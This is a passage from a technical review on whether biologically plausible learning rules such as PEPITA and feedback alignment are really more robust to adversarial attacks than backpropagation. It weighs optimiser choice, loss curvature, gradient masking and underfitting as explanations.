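There is better evidence that the way a network updates its weights can affect robustness. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained networks on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. All three methods use gradients from backpropagation, but Adam and RMSProp adapt the step size for each weight. For each method, Ma and colleagues tried many learning rates and kept the network with the highest clean validation accuracy.

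The three methods gave similar clean accuracy, but the SGD networks were clearly more accurate under random noise and under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks from AutoAttack. The result also held for vision transformers and for an audio dataset. Because clean accuracy was similar, underfitting cannot explain the difference in robustness.

Ma and colleagues attribute the differences to how networks use patterns that carry little information, such as the faint high-frequency detail in photographs. Removing these patterns from the training images hardly affects clean accuracy, so training does little to control how a network uses them. The optimiser can affect that use. Suppose a linear model starts with zero weights and learns to output 1 for the input (1, 0.01). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, whereas a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient changes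 both weights equally.

| Method | Final weights | Output | Largest change, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | Largest change, ℓ∞ budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1.00, 0.01) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sign of the gradient | (0.99, 0.99) | 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Both models are exactly right on the clean input, but the second gives a large weight to the faint feature, which an attacker can exploit. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model with three inputs. They also find that deep networks trained with SGD usually have a smaller Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input.

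This mechanism gives feedback alignment and PEPITA no advantage over backpropagation with SGD. In feedback alignment, the first layer's update is an error signal multiplied by the input x, so faint features receive small changes, just as in backpropagation. PEPITA multiplies its signal by x + Fe, which is nearly the same as x. The optimiser could still distort a comparison if researchers trained one rule with SGD and another with Adam. Tristany Farinha and colleagues avoided this by using SGD with momentum for both rules.

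### Evidence from curvature

Results from recurrent networks suggest that biologically plausible rules may find less smooth solutions than backpropagation. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues compared backpropagation through time with three rules that leave out the parts of the gradient that a brain could not easily compute, using three tasks, including one in which the network receives an MNIST digit as a sequence. The alternative rules had a larger and more variable gap between training and test accuracy. They also tended to reach weights where the loss has high curvature, so a small change in the weights raises it sharply.

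Step size explains part of the difference between learning rules. If the loss near a minimum is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. When λ exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time, so training cannot settle there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. A rule that moves only a tenth as far along the gradient could settle at a curvature of up to 200.

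Liu, Ghosh and colleagues prove a related bound for a simple recurrent network, with the maximum curvature inversely proportional to ρ. They measured ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, which would raise the bound by a factor of 3 to 50. When they shortened backpropagation's steps by the same factor, it also reached steep regions and generalised worse. Raising the alternative rules' learning rates did not solve the problem, because this also enlarged the part of the update at right angles to the gradient and made training unstable.

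Curvature with respect to the weights is related to sensitivity to the input. Changing the input by d has the same effect on the first layer as changing its weights:

W₁(x + d) = (W₁ + W₁d xᵀ/‖x‖²) x

A network that is sensitive to small weight changes may therefore be sensitive to small input changes, which would make these rules less robust. But curvature is an average over all training examples, while an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. Liu and Lajoie (2022) presented the work as a study of robustness in an earlier conference abstract, but neither the abstract nor the later paper tested adversarial examples.

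The result may not apply to PEPITA or feedback alignment either, because the three rules leave out connections through time, which a feedforward network does not have. *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (Liu, Yang and Cueva, 2025) reports that networks trained with biologically plausible rules had similar dynamics to those trained with backpropagation through time at comparable accuracy. In the 2022 study, however, the difference in curvature remained when the researchers stopped backpropagation early to match the other rule's test accuracy.

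Gradient masking explains PEPITA's apparent robustness at high learning rates more easily than the link between step size and curvature does. Large steps rule out the most sharply curved minima, which could also make the network more robust, but this effect should be gradual. On MNIST, raising PEPITA's learning rate by about half would lower the curvature limit by only a third, yet accuracy under PGD rose from almost zero to over 97%.

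Researchers could use Yang and colleagues' measure of smoothness to test directly whether PEPITA networks are smoother. They could train networks with each rule to the same clean accuracy, then search for the steepest change in the class scores near each test image. Using scores from before the softmax would prevent saturation from making a network look smooth. If PEPITA networks are smoother, they should also do better under gradient-free attacks.

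### Underfitting

A network can lose little clean accuracy in robust training because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, robust training lowers clean accuracy from 99.9% to 95% by making the classifier ignore the weak features. A poor learner that never found those features would start at 95% and lose nothing. The two learners would end up with the same classifier, so the poor learner's smaller loss would not be an advantage.

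After robust training on CIFAR-10, PEPITA ended up with higher clean accuracy than backpropagation. Underfitting alone should not produce this result, because PEPITA is the weaker rule. Its lower starting accuracy accounts for only about a third of the difference in how much clean accuracy the two rules lost.

Low clean accuracy does not by itself make a network robust. BioTorch's feedback-alignment network was over 20 points less accurate than its backpropagation network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but it had no advantage under the Square attack. Apparently it also learned fragile features, but learned them less well.

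A network may also underfit the attacked images in its training set. Tristany Farinha and colleagues trained on clean and attacked images together, so a rule that learns hard examples poorly might fit mainly the clean ones. The network would then keep its clean accuracy but gain little robustness. This would explain PEPITA's result on CIFAR-100. It could explain the CIFAR-10 result only if PGD greatly overstated the network's robustness.

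Researchers could test whether underfitting explains PEPITA's smaller loss of clean accuracy by weakening a backpropagation network, for example by using fewer hidden units, until it matches PEPITA's clean accuracy under ordinary training. They would then train both networks adversarially. If both lost the same amount of clean accuracy, underfitting would be a sufficient explanation. Researchers could also improve PEPITA by adjusting its feedback matrix during training, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. If underfitting had kept PEPITA's loss of clean accuracy small, that loss should then grow.

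Training PEPITA networks on Ilyas and colleagues' randomly mislabelled images would test more directly whether they learn fragile features. If they don't learn them, they should score little better than chance on ordinary test images. If they scored almost as well as backpropagation networks, this form of the underfitting explanation would be wrong.

### Explanations that remain open

The table shows the status of each explanation for the robustness reported with each rule. Differences in architecture could also explain the robustness reported with equilibrium propagation.

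| Learning rule | Feedback pathway | Failed attacks | Smoother functions | Underfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEPITA | Doubtful, since the same pathway gave no robustness at some learning rates | Open, with saturated outputs the likeliest cause | Open, but no direct evidence | Partial explanation at most on CIFAR-10 |
| Feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment | Doubtful, since neither had an advantage under Square | Explains most of the reported robustness | Open for few-pixel attacks and transferred examples | Open in deep networks |
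| Sign-symmetric rules | Doubtful, for the same reason | Probably explains most of the robustness to gradient attacks | Open for few-pixel attacks | Unlikely on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was close to backpropagation's |
| Local error | No clear support | Explains most of the reported robustness | Open | Open, since clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about ten points lower |
| Equilibrium propagation | Ruled out, since feedback uses the forward weights | Unlikely to explain the advantage under Square | Open | Unlikely on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was equal |
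| Inoue and colleagues' Hebbian rule | Does not apply, since hidden layers receive no error signal | Open, since the study used only gradient attacks | Open | Open |
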